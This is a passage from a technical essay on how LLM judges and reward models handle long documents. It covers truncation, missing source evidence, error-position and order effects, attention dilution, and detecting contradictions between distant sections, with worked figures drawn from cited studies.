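The small scalar model that leads Huang and colleagues' table belongs to a family described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). The family's seven main models and one experimental version have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and all were trained with a maximum of 16,000 tokens, which covers most but not all of the training samples. On the model card, Skywork gives the exact limit as 16,384 tokens and recommends staying within it when using the models.

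The congestion report fits easily, but many long documents don't. The table shows how much of a document passes three limits: the 2,048 tokens used to train the *CRISP* models, the 4,096 used in the example, and Skywork's 16,384. All the document lengths except the congestion report's come from Chen and colleagues.

| Document | Tokens | 2,048 limit | 4,096 limit | 16,384 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
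| Congestion report | 12,000 | 17% | 34% | 100% |
| Average human survey in SurGE | 23,419 | 9% | 17% | 70% |
| Average survey by AutoSurvey, a machine system | 47,028 | 4% | 9% | 35% |
| Longest report in DeepResearch Bench | about 158,000 | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Good results on the much shorter responses in *Long-form RewardBench* say little about such documents.

Truncation can also make a document appear to have faults it doesn't have. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, a judge would receive all of the simple system's short survey in SurGE but only the first 70 per cent of the average human survey, which it could reasonably mark down as unfinished.

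### What a truncated pair teaches

Truncation during training affects what a reward model can learn. Take two drafts of the congestion report that are identical except in section 7. Draft A calculates the buses from the 12 per cent forecast and draft B from the rejected 30 per cent, so experts prefer A. If the tokenizer cuts both from the right at 4,096 tokens, it produces the same input $z$ for each. The scores are equal, and the Bradley-Terry loss is

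$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(z) - r(z)\bigr) = -\log \tfrac{1}{2} = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

Training changes the weights by following the gradient of this loss, which is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\bigl(1 - \sigma(0)\bigr)\bigl(\nabla r(z) - \nabla r(z)\bigr) = 0$$

This is true for any weights, so the loss for this pair is always $\ln 2$ and the model learns nothing from it. If a tenth of the training pairs are like this, they add a constant 0.069 to the average loss.

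Most real pairs have different openings, which can be worse. Suppose draft B also has the clearer introduction, but the experts still prefer A because of the buses. The model receives only the two openings and a label favoring A, so training pushes it to score clear introductions lower. If errors in later sections are unrelated to the quality of the openings, such cases mostly add noise. If careless writers tend to make mistakes throughout, the model learns to predict the quality of the later sections from the introduction. Its predictions will often be right, but not for a report with a good introduction and a bad calculation.

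### Visible failures

Some judges return no valid verdict when a prompt is too long. Chen and colleagues found this in LongJudgeBench, where prompts sometimes exceeded a model's context window, especially when they included references and rubrics as well as the documents. These overflows, together with refusals on safety grounds, were concentrated in a few combinations of model, dataset and setting.

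The four surveys in a typical SurGE prompt total about 115,000 tokens. A 128,000-token context window would hold them and about 13,000 tokens of instructions and response, but not a reference as long as the average human survey. The longest report in DeepResearch Bench would exceed that window on its own.

Overflow probably doesn't explain why the judges did so badly on survey structure when they had both a rubric and references. Qwen3-Max fell from 82.1 per cent on structure with references alone to 49.6 per cent with both, but on the content of the same surveys it rose slightly, from 73.2 to 75.6 per cent. An overflow caused by the length of the surveys should have affected both structure and content.

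A visible failure is inconvenient, but the user then knows to choose a model with a larger window, shorten the reference or submit a summary. Benchmarks can still make silent truncation look better. Suppose that 20 per cent of pairs are too long and that two judges are each right on 70 per cent of the rest. If one fails openly on the long pairs and the benchmark counts failures as errors, that judge scores 56 per cent. If the other silently truncates the long pairs and guesses at random, it scores 66 per cent, although it has no more of the relevant text.

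One can test whether a scalar reward model receives the end of a report by replacing the last section with nonsense and scoring the report again. If the two scores are identical to the last decimal place, the section almost certainly never reached the model.

### How a benchmark can hide truncation

A benchmark reveals truncation only if the missing text matters to the verdict. It hardly mattered in three standard groups of tests for document ranking, in which a model orders documents by their relevance to a query. In *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking*, Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 models with a baseline that applied the same model to at most the first 512 tokens. No model with access to longer text beat the baseline by more than 5 per cent on average.

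*Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding* (Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that documents in the main collection, MS MARCO, average about 1,400 tokens. The baseline therefore typically received little more than a third of the text. It lost so little because the passage that made a document relevant usually came early, beginning within the first 477 tokens in 86 per cent of cases. In a related dataset, where people had marked the passages by hand, the figure was 84 per cent. Documents in Robust04, another of the collections, average only about 600 tokens, so the baseline missed less of the text.

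To check this explanation, Boytsov and colleagues built a collection called MS MARCO FarRelevant, in which the relevant passage never starts within the first 512 tokens. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the relevant document. First place counts as 1 and tenth place as 0.1. If the relevant document is among 100 candidates in random order, the expected value is

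$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100}\frac{1}{k} \approx 0.052$$

The table shows results for models trained on the ordinary collection, before and after further training on 50,000 queries from the new one.

| Model | Text it receives | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | first 512 tokens | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| MaxP | all parts separately, keeping the highest score | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| MOSAIC | whole document | 0.120 | 0.397 |
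| Longformer | whole document | 0.233 | 0.399 |
| PARADE Transformer | all parts, combined by a second network | 0.243 | 0.419 |

The truncated model did worse than random at first, probably because it ranked irrelevant documents with a matching opening above the relevant one. MOSAIC received the relevant passage but initially made poor use of it, and further training more than tripled its score. Its architecture could evidently handle later text, but its original training had rarely required it to. The 2025 version also tested RankGPT, which uses general language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to rank documents, and found it performed no better than random on FarRelevant. Attempts to remove the bias from the training data had limited success.

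The comparison with a truncated baseline would work just as well for judges of quality. If a judge agrees with experts equally often when it receives only the first third of each report, the benchmark doesn't show that the judge uses the rest. The lesson about training probably applies too. If the openings are usually enough to predict which document in a training pair was preferred, a reward model gets little training signal to use later sections, even if they fit in its context window.

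The 5 per cent figure doesn't carry over to reports, because one good passage can make a document relevant to a query, while a report's quality depends on all its sections and how they fit together. The position of relevant passages on web pages also doesn't show where reports go wrong, and the inputs in the earlier version never exceeded 1,431 tokens. A judge that sees only the start of each report might still do well on a benchmark, but it would do so because the opening shows how well the author writes. Testing it on pairs of reports with identical openings and different later sections would remove that clue, as FarRelevant removed the early relevant passages.

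### Evidence outside the document

A judge that receives the whole document may still lack the evidence needed to detect a flaw. Suppose the consultant's traffic survey covered the whole year, and section 2 of the congestion report was wrong to reject it. The report could still be internally consistent, and the judge would need the survey to find the error.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how much source evidence matters by giving the same judge the same text with and without its source. The texts were answers, summaries, translations and similar outputs, not long reports. In one case, an assistant claimed that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. Without the passages, the judge found no fault in three attempts. When it also received them, including one that gave a price range per square foot,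 it flagged the answer.

A better judge didn't make up for the missing source. On 1,100 claims, three judges from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude Opus 4.8 had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty claims that the judge flags and the share of sound claims that it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5.)

Before scoring the results, Kumar and colleagues also sorted 49 categories of error by how much of the evidence lay outside the text. The source tended to help more when more of the evidence lay outside (Spearman correlation 0.646). On average, the source raised the share of errors found by 21 percentage points where all the evidence was outside the text, and lowered that share by 10 points where all the evidence was inside.

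Part of the correlation comes from two language pairs, both translations out of English, where giving the judge the source made it 7 to 11 points worse. Without those pairs the correlation is 0.578, below the target of 0.6 that Kumar and colleagues had set. The source also helped very little with dialogue, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.639, and with summaries of long documents, where it rose from 0.689 to 0.700. For the long documents, the judge had the evidence but apparently couldn't use it, and asking it to restate the source first lowered balanced accuracy to 0.665.

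The correlation itself warrants caution. The 49 categories come from only four datasets, so they aren't independent. For some categories, another language model decided whether the judge's complaint matched an error that people had marked, and no person checked the matches. On one of these datasets, a stricter matching rule turned a gain of 26 points into a loss of 3. The study is also a company preprint. The accuracy figures for the 1,100 claims are more reliable because they use human labels directly.

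Checking an answer for internal contradictions did not replace checking it against the source. When Kumar and colleagues added a detector for such contradictions, the share of errors found without the source fell from 65 to 30 per cent. The answers were internally consistent but contradicted their sources. The evidence against the bus calculation, by contrast, is already in the report, but a judge with every source could still miss it by failing to compare sections 2 and 7.

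The kind of extra material also matters. On news summaries, giving the judge the original article raised its balanced accuracy from 0.565 to 0.769, but adding a good human summary lowered it to 0.618. The judge started flagging correct sentences, probably because the human summary didn't mention the same facts. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. This fits LongJudgeBench, where references helped most with checking final answers.

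Missing evidence does more harm when a system acts on the judge's feedback. Kumar and colleagues had models revise responses that initially met 84 per cent of their formal requirements, such as length or format. That share fell to 70 per cent when the models revised using feedback from a judge that hadn't received the requirements, and rose to 87 per cent when they were told to revise without feedback.

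## How the position of an error affects whether it counts

A judge can receive the full congestion report and still treat an error differently depending on where it appears. This within-document position effect can arise because the judge misses errors more often in some places, or because it detects them everywhere but weights them differently. Different weights can be reasonable, since a wrong figure in a summary does more damage than the same figure in an appendix. Good tests therefore place comparable errors at many positions in many texts, so that such differences average out.

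### Why the middle of a text may have less influence

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, popularized the idea that language models neglect the middle of a text. Liu's team gave models a question and several documents, and varied the position of the document that contained the answer. Accuracy was high when that document was near the beginning or end and dropped when it was in between, forming a U-shaped curve. The models, including GPT-3.5, are now several generations old, and their task was answering questions, not grading. The paper matters here mainly because researchers have since proposed theories to explain its curve.

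These theories start from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In each layer, attention heads update a token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. A head computes a score, or logit, for each token it can use, and the softmax function converts these logits into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes a weighted average of the tokens' content. A residual connection adds the result to the token's existing vector instead of replacing that vector.

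Models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This favors the beginning of the text. Suppose a text has three tokens, with equal weights at every step and no residual connections. After one layer, a third of the last token's content comes from each of the three. But half of the second token's content now comes from the first, so in the next layer the last token also receives content from the first token through the second. After two layers, the shares are 61 per cent for the first token, 28 for the second and 11 for the third. If residual connections let every token keep half of its content in each layer, the shares after two layers are 32, 24 and 44 per cent, and the middle token has the least influence.

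Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extends this calculation to any depth and length. For a very long text, $H$ layers and no residual connections, the influence of the text at relative position $x$ (0 at the start, 1 at the end) on the last token is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, this is 1 everywhere. With two layers, it is 4.6 at a point 1 per cent into the text, 0.69 halfway through and 0.01 at 99 per cent. Residual connections add a spike at the final token. An untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, closely matched the full theory on inputs of 2,048 tokens (rank correlation 0.99), so the U-shape exists before training.

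In the trained version of the same model, the U-shape remained, but sharp peaks appeared on top of it. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the peaks fell at the boundaries between excerpts. Headings in a report might similarly give the start of each section extra influence. Chowdhury doesn't claim that this measure of influence predicts accuracy, or that models can't overcome the bias.

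The spike at the end also gives a report's conclusion little help, because it covers only the last token, and in a judge's prompt that token often belongs to the instructions after the report. An advantage for the whole last section needs another cause, such as the position encoding, which gives the model the order of the tokens. ALiBi lowers the attention logit between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. RoPE rotates vectors by angles that depend on position, which also tends to favor nearby tokens in trained models.

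Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combine the three factors in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that causal masking shifts influence toward the start of the text, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favor recent tokens shift it toward the end. They compared the theory with ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters on three collections of text. Influence would have to move by an average of 9 per cent of the text's length to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, compared with 62 per cent for an earlier theory by Xinyi Wu and colleagues, which leaves out residual connections and puts all the influence on the first token.

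The main experiments used texts of only 256 tokens, about 2 per cent of the congestion report, with further tests at 2,048. They also measured how much each token affects next-word prediction, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between this influence and task performance to future work. The theories give good reasons to test judges for position effects, but they can't predict how large the effects will be for a particular judge.

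Attention weights can also mislead because many models put disproportionate weight on the first few tokens, a pattern called an attention sink. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) links this pattern to causal masking. A common explanation is that a head's weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. A large weight on the first tokens therefore doesn't show that the judge read section 1 carefully, especially since those tokens usually belong to the instructions.

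### Dilution in longer texts

Since the weights sum to one, more tokens also means more competition. Suppose one token is relevant and its logit exceeds all the others by $g$. In a text of $n$ tokens, its weight is

$$w = \frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}$$

With $g = 5$, the weight falls from 0.13 at 1,000 tokens to 0.015 at 10,000. The token needs a lead of $\ln(n-1)$ to keep half of the total weight. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a close value, $\ln(n)$.

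| Tokens | Weight with a lead of 5 | Weight with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.129 | 0.957 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.688 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.181 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 0.022 | 13.8 |

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that if the logits are bounded, every attention weight eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Attention sinks take up part of the total weight, which leaves even less for the other tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) argues that losing half of the weight to a sink does more harm at a million tokens than at four thousand.

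But the table also shows how a model can compensate. Each tenfold increase in length requires only 2.3 more in the lead, and training can produce larger logits. Developers can also build the adjustment into the model. One method described in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) multiplies all logits by $s \ln n$, where $s$ is a constant. A lead of $g$ then becomes $gs\ln n$, and the weight is

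$$w = \frac{n^{gs}}{n^{gs} + n - 1}$$

If $gs = 1$, the token keeps about half of the weight at any length. According to *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), attention collapses onto the single best match if logits grow too quickly. That would be unhelpful where a head needs several passages at once.

A model also has many attention heads in every layer, and each computes its own weights. One head can pick out numbers while another tracks headings, and later layers can combine their outputs. Having multiple heads matters because a single softmax head has limited capacity. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) finds that such a head selects relevant tokens well when they make up a small fraction of the text, but gets worse as that fraction grows.

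*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that dilution need not change a layer's output. If the other tokens contribute almost nothing, the normalization step that follows can scale the weak signal back up. The formula for the weight $w$ therefore describes one head under simple assumptions and can't predict a judge's accuracy. It also has no term for position, so dilution could explain why a judge misses more errors in longer texts, but not why it would miss more of them in the middle.

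### Inserted errors in responses of up to 8,000 tokens

Huang and colleagues tested both effects on judges. They took 100 instructions from *Long-form RewardBench*, leaving out mathematical reasoning because an inserted error would disrupt the later steps. Gemini 2.5 wrote eight responses to each instruction, ranging from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers then made two versions of each response, one with a false statement that GPT-4o had written to fit the surrounding text and one with a similar but true statement in the same place. A parallel set used harmful phrases and harmless counterparts. Because both versions contained an insertion, a model couldn't identify the bad one just by noticing an interruption.

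The insertions were spread evenly through the text, at a rate of one per 1,000 tokens, and the full test had 7,200 pairs. Huang and colleagues ran it on two models from 2024. GPT-4o did fairly well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally declined as responses got longer. It was also less accurate when the error was in the middle than when it was near either end. The scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was much less sensitive to length and was most accurate on errors toward the end.

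If these patterns carried over to the congestion report, GPT-4o would be most likely to miss a false statement in section 5, and the scalar model would be more likely to miss one in section 1 than in section 9. But the longest responses in the test are only two thirds as long as the report, and the errors were simple. GPT-4o wrote each false statement from its immediate context, and a harmful phrase is usually recognizable without any context. The test therefore measures how well a model finds a local fault in a long text, which a model could do without comparing two sections.

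It is unclear how many errors each flawed response contained. Huang and colleagues state that the number of insertions grew with length, which suggests eight errors in a response of 8,000 tokens and one in a response of 1,000. In that case, the longer flawed versions should have been easier to recognize, and GPT-4o's decline would understate the effect of length. The total number of pairs points to a different design:

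$$100 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 8) \times 2 = 7{,}200$$

This is exactly the result if each pair contains a single error and an 8,000-token response supplies eight pairs, one for each position. If all the errors were in the same response, there would be one pair per response and error type, or 1,600 in total. Having a single error per pair would also make accuracy by position easier to calculate.

Under that reading, the longer responses surround the same error with more correct text. GPT-4o might detect a false statement in an 8,000-token response and still rate the two versions equally, so a wrong verdict doesn't prove that it missed the error.

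Huang and colleagues suggest that the scalar model does better on late errors because of its training pairs. Both texts in a pair start with the same instruction and differ only after it, so the model learns to concentrate on the later part. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and it seems incomplete. It could explain why a model gives little weight to the instruction, but errors early in a response also come after the instruction. With a response of 8,000 tokens, almost the entire input can differ.

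Another possible explanation is the architecture, since a scalar model computes its score at the last token and information about an early error may fade before it gets there. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could train one copy of a model on pairs that differ only early in the response and another copy on pairs that differ only late. If both copies still did best on late errors, the training pairs would be an unlikely cause.

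### Altered sentences in short documents

*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different task, scoring how similar two documents were in meaning from 0 to 100. The documents were Wikipedia passages, identical except for one sentence, which was altered by inserting a "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name, place or date with another. The altered sentence had zero to nine sentences before it and zero to nine after it, giving 100 combinations of position and length. In half the settings, the surrounding sentences came from an unrelated document.

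The seven models were GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the open model Gemma 4. Each scored at least 100 document pairs in every setting. Scores for alterations in the first and second halves differed significantly in 31 of 42 combinations of model, alteration and context, but most of the differences were small. With the original context, the differences were at most about one point for five of the models. GPT-4o penalized early alterations by up to 5.3 points more than late ones, and Gemma 4 by up to 6.0 points more.

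For comparison, models often gave a different score when they scored the same pair of single sentences again. The two scores differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average, depending on the model. A position effect of one point would hardly matter for a single document, though it could add up over thousands of documents.

The position of an error made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. This is encouraging, but it partly reflects how generously Sol scored. When one sentence was negated in a document of 15 to 19 sentences, Sol gave 99 per cent of pairs a score of 90 or more, compared with only 16 per cent for GPT-4o. Scores that are nearly all close to 100 can't vary much with position. But Sol's position effect was also small in shorter documents, where its scores varied more, so generous scoring doesn't fully explain the result.

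For GPT-4o and Gemma 4, the position effect already appeared in documents of five sentences or fewer, which are too short for dilution or a neglected middle to be a plausible cause. The prompt's wording made a large difference. The standard prompt described what scores in each quarter of the scale meant. When Aksoy and colleagues removed these descriptions, Gemma's position effect for negated sentences dropped from 6.0 points to 0.9. This suggests that the model detected the alterations in both halves but weighted them differently. A position effect measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

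The study also offers some evidence that judges take context into account, at least within 19 sentences. In 19 of 21 combinations of model and alteration, scores were higher when the surrounding sentences were unrelated, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues think an alteration is worse among related sentences because it can contradict them. The models may also have given less weight to a change that had nothing to do with the rest of the document.

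Scores rose with length for every model, roughly as one would expect if a judge simply counted unchanged sentences. For a document of $k$ sentences with one alteration, that rule gives

$$100 \cdot \frac{k-1}{k}$$

which is 80 for five sentences and 94.7 for nineteen. The congestion report has about 450 sentences, so the rule would give 99.8, and a judge that scores in whole numbers would round this to 100. Similarity isn't quality, and a sensible judge of quality would penalize a serious error by more than its share of the text. But the calculation shows how a judge could detect a reversed claim in a long report and still give the same score.

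Detection was also easier here than in ordinary judging because the models could compare the altered document with the original. Someone who asks a judge to grade a report rarely has a correct copy to supply.

### Fewer errors found in longer translations

In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) had three models list the errors in machine translations and rate their severity. They gave the models the same material at three lengths. The shortest items had one or a few sentences and averaged 103 tokens for source and translation together. Whole documents averaged 507 tokens, and groups of five randomly chosen documents averaged 2,713. The reference errors for the longer items were the combined human annotations for the short ones, so a judge unaffected by length would have found the same errors each time.

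All three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found significantly fewer errors in the longer items. GPT-4o and Haiku also got worse at ranking the translation systems by quality. These are older models, but they struggled at modest lengths. Even the longest items are less than a quarter as long as the congestion report.

One likely cause is the usual length of model responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens on average when it checked a whole document, but its lists totalled about 1,000 tokens when it checked the same document in pieces. Domhan and Zhu point out that 99 per cent of ordinary chat responses are shorter than 516 tokens. Models may therefore stop listing errors once their response reaches a typical length, whether or not they have detected more.

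Domhan and Zhu also gave models the full source and translation but asked them to check only one sentence at a time. This largely stabilized the number of errors reported across lengths, and on long inputs the reported errors matched the human annotations better. The whole text was still in the context window, so a long input didn't by itself prevent the models from finding errors. But the result doesn't rule out uneven reading, because the prompt repeated the sentence after the document, which put it near the end of the input and told the models where to look.

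Other remedies were less consistent. Adding five examples of about the same length as the test item helped only slightly, and also asking for an overall quality score didn't make the ranking of long texts more accurate. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 43,307 annotated examples of all three lengths worked much better. The fine-tuned model ranked systems well even though it listed fewer errors in short texts than the other methods did, so a method that lists more errors isn't always better.

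The study measures the effect of length, not position, and a reader can see most of the errors within a single sentence. Domhan and Zhu didn't examine consistency across a document, and five unrelated documents share no argument to check. In the congestion report, the sentence-by-sentence method would probably miss the 30 per cent figure unless the prompt also asked for comparison with other sections.

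### Swapping two documents is a different test

The effect of an error's position is easy to confuse with the effect of candidate order, meaning which of two documents comes first in the prompt, because researchers often call both "position bias". Chen and colleagues measured the candidate-order effect in LongJudgeBench without rubrics or references. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted the pair as inconsistent if the judge chose the same position both times, which meant it preferred a different document after the swap. On creative writing, the inconsistency rate ranged from 10.6 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 to 78.7 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

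A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would be inconsistent on half of the pairs. GPT-4o-mini's rate is far higher, which means that it often chose a position whatever the documents contained. Consistency is also different from accuracy, as one can see by separating the two. An inconsistent pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it contributes 50 per cent to the average. If a judge is inconsistent on a share $s$ of pairs and its overall accuracy is $A$, its accuracy on the consistent pairs is

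$$a = \frac{A - s/2}{1 - s}$$

provided there are no ties or failed calls. The last column of the table applies this formula. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Inconsistent, medical reviews | Inconsistent, creative writing | Accuracy, creative writing | Accuracy on consistent pairs, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 23.3 | 10.6 | 55.9 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 21.1 | 16.0 | 61.6 | 63.8 |
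| GLM-5.1 | 33.3 | 17.9 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 37.8 | 21.3 | 63.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 38.9 | 43.0 | 58.8 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.6 | 46.0 | 52.7 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.6 | 62.0 | 58.4 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.9 | 78.7 | 51.1 | 55.4 |

Kimi-K2.6 is the most consistent judge of creative writing when the order of the two texts is swapped, but the verdicts that stay the same match those of the human evaluators only 57 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changes its preference on most pairs, but its unchanged verdicts match the evaluators' 72 per cent of the time. The 72 per cent figure is based on only about 100 pairs, so it could easily be off by nine points. Still, judging each pair in both orders and discarding the verdicts that change would probably be worthwhile with DeepSeek, but it would make little difference with Kimi.

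None of these rates shows which passages a judge used. Swapping two documents changes their order but leaves each error in the same place within its document. A judge that relied entirely on the opening paragraphs could therefore be perfectly consistent, because it would prefer the same opening in either order. A judge that took every sentence into account could still be inconsistent if it found two stories equally good and chose the first one each time.

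Uneven reading could in principle cause some of the reversals. In a prompt with two 12,000-token reports, the first report's conclusion is in the middle of the input, and swapping the reports moves it to the end. But a preference for the first document would also produce reversals, and the reversal rate doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

Separating the effects of document order and error position requires moving the error within the document as well as swapping the documents. One could make nine copies of the congestion report, each with a comparable false statement in a different section, and have the judge compare each copy with a clean version in both orders. Averaging over the two orders would cancel out a general preference for the first or second document. If, across many reports and false statements, the judge caught the errors in sections 1 and 9 but missed those in section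 5, the difference would be due to the error's position within the document.

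## Detecting contradictions between distant sections

Finding the error in the congestion report requires comparing section 7 with section 2.

### From two passages to a lower score

To mark the report down for this error, a judge must complete five steps. It must represent the claim in section 2 accurately, including the fact that the report rejects the 30 per cent estimate rather than just mentioning it. It must recall that claim when it processes section 7 and recognize the conflict, which takes some inference if section 7 gives the figure without mentioning the consultant. It must then retain the conflict through two more sections until it reaches a verdict, and give the error enough weight to change the score.

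The average effect on the score is

$$\Delta = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,w$$

where $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the chances that each of the first four steps succeeds once the earlier ones have, and $w$ is the penalty. If every chance is 0.9 and the penalty is one point, the score falls by 0.66 points on average. With the same chances and a penalty of 0.1, it falls by 0.07, which nobody would notice. A test that asks a judge whether a document contradicts itself measures the first four steps and leaves out $w$.

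A judge also has to work out which claims to compare. A document with 15 sections and 20 claims in each has 300 claims, which make

$$\frac{300 \times 299}{2} = 44{,}850$$

pairs. Each section has 190 pairs of its own, or 2,850 in all, so 42,000 pairs (94 per cent) cross from one section to another. Doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Attention lets each token draw on all earlier ones at once, so a language model doesn't go through these pairs one at a time. The number of pairs matters more for its effect on false alarms. A checker that wrongly flagged one consistent pair in a thousand would report about 42 nonexistent contradictions between sections.

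*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) tested a checker of this kind on short stories as a baseline. A small model, trained to recognize whether one sentence contradicts another, compared every pair of sentences in a story. It flagged every story with a plot hole, but also more than 90 per cent of those without one, and it located the error in only 2 per cent of the flawed stories. Many pairs of sentences conflict in isolation but not in context, such as one that describes a character as alive and another, later in the plot, that describes the same character as dead.

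### Short stories with one changed situation

The study by de Langis and colleagues, the source of the earlier example about Mary and her cheeseburger, comes closest to showing where the five steps fail. It uses 25 pairs of short stories. Psychologists had written 18 of the pairs for experiments on human reading, and the researchers drafted the other seven with Claude and revised them with psychologists' advice. The two versions of a story differ in only one situation. In one pair, a later target sentence has Tim putting on old, faded jeans, which is incoherent in the version where he is going to a formal restaurant but fits the situation in the other.

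The researchers ran six open models on the stories. All six assigned the target sentence a lower probability in the incoherent version, so the earlier situation did affect how they processed it. The researchers then trained probes, which are linear classifiers, to identify the version from a model's hidden state. One probe used the hidden state at the end of the target sentence, and another used the one at the end of the story. Both versions of each story were kept together in either the training data or the test data, so no probe was trained on one version of a story and tested on the other.

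The models also rated each story's coherence and quality from 1 to 7, each under 30 variations of the prompt. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent and the average ratings.

| Model | Probe, target sentence | Probe, end of story | Coherence rating, coherent version | Coherence rating, incoherent version | Difference between these means | Difference as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 66.7 | 6.26 | 6.03 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
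| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2 | 81.7 | 6.47 | 4.61 | 1.86 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0 | 68.3 | 6.63 | 6.61 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8 | 81.7 | 6.21 | 5.53 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84.2 | 62.5 | 6.17 | 5.00 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85.0 | 60.0 | 6.17 | 5.97 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The printed differences don't match the means beside them, and rounding can explain only the mismatch for Qwen3 8B. The means are probably more reliable, because the separate results for the 18 original stories give similar gaps, including 0.23 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The main finding holds with either set of figures. Four of the six models scored incoherent stories less than a point below coherent ones, and Qwen2.5 7B barely distinguished them.

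At the target sentence, the probes were right at least 80 per cent of the time. By the end of the story, accuracy fell to between 60 and 68 per cent for the four smaller models, which de Langis and colleagues describe as near chance (50 per cent). With only 50 stories, guessing could produce 60 per cent accuracy. The stories are short and simple, so neither truncation nor length can explain the drop in accuracy or the weak ratings.

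The comparison between probes and ratings is somewhat unfair, because a probe is trained on labeled examples and applied to the right sentence, while a judge has to find that sentence without such help. The prompts may also have added some noise, since one of the three wordings of the coherence question asked for the story's "quality" on a scale from poor to high coherence. But a simpler true-or-false question about whether the story seemed coherent didn't produce better results.

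de Langis and colleagues conclude that reasoning before answering didn't substantially improve the ratings. That fits the distilled Llama model, but Qwen3 8B separated the versions by 1.17 points and Qwen2.5 7B by 0.02. Qwen3 is also a newer model, so reasoning may not be what made the difference. Its reasoning sometimes went wrong in the other direction, as when it found it odd that a character did extra workouts before and after his walks.

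### Two explanations for the fading signal

de Langis and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in probe accuracy. One is that the model loses the distinction between coherent and incoherent stories as it processes later text. The other is that the information stays at the target sentence, where later tokens can retrieve it through attention, but doesn't automatically travel to the end.

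The causal mask rules out the most literal version of the first explanation. Later text can't change the vectors a model has already computed for earlier tokens, so the information at the tokens describing Tim's jeans remains however long the story continues. It's still unclear whether the model can use that information when it processes later tokens.

The answer matters a great deal for a scalar reward model, which scores only the last token's vector. If later tokens can't retrieve the information, adjusting the final scoring layer won't help, and developers would have to change how the underlying model processes text. If they can, ordinary training on pairs of documents that differ only in a contradiction could teach the model to retrieve it at the last token. The probes were most accurate in the middle and upper layers, which leaves some later layers where this could happen.

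The ratings don't settle whether losing the signal caused the weak ratings. De Langis and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1 70B had both the best probe result at the end of the story and the largest gap in ratings, which fits that explanation. But Qwen2.5 72B had the same probe accuracy at the end and a gap only about a third as large, so the information was still present but had little effect on its verdict.

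The probes may also have detected surprise rather than incoherence. A contradictory sentence is usually unexpected, but so is a good plot twist or an important research finding. A reward model that penalized everything unexpected would do well on these 25 pairs but give many good documents low scores.

### Broken settings and broken character traits

In ten of the pairs, an event conflicts with the setting, such as when Tim wears jeans to a formal restaurant. In the other 15, a character breaks an established trait, as Mary does. The probes were generally more accurate on conflicts with the setting. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models can detect these conflicts from general knowledge about restaurants, but can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story.

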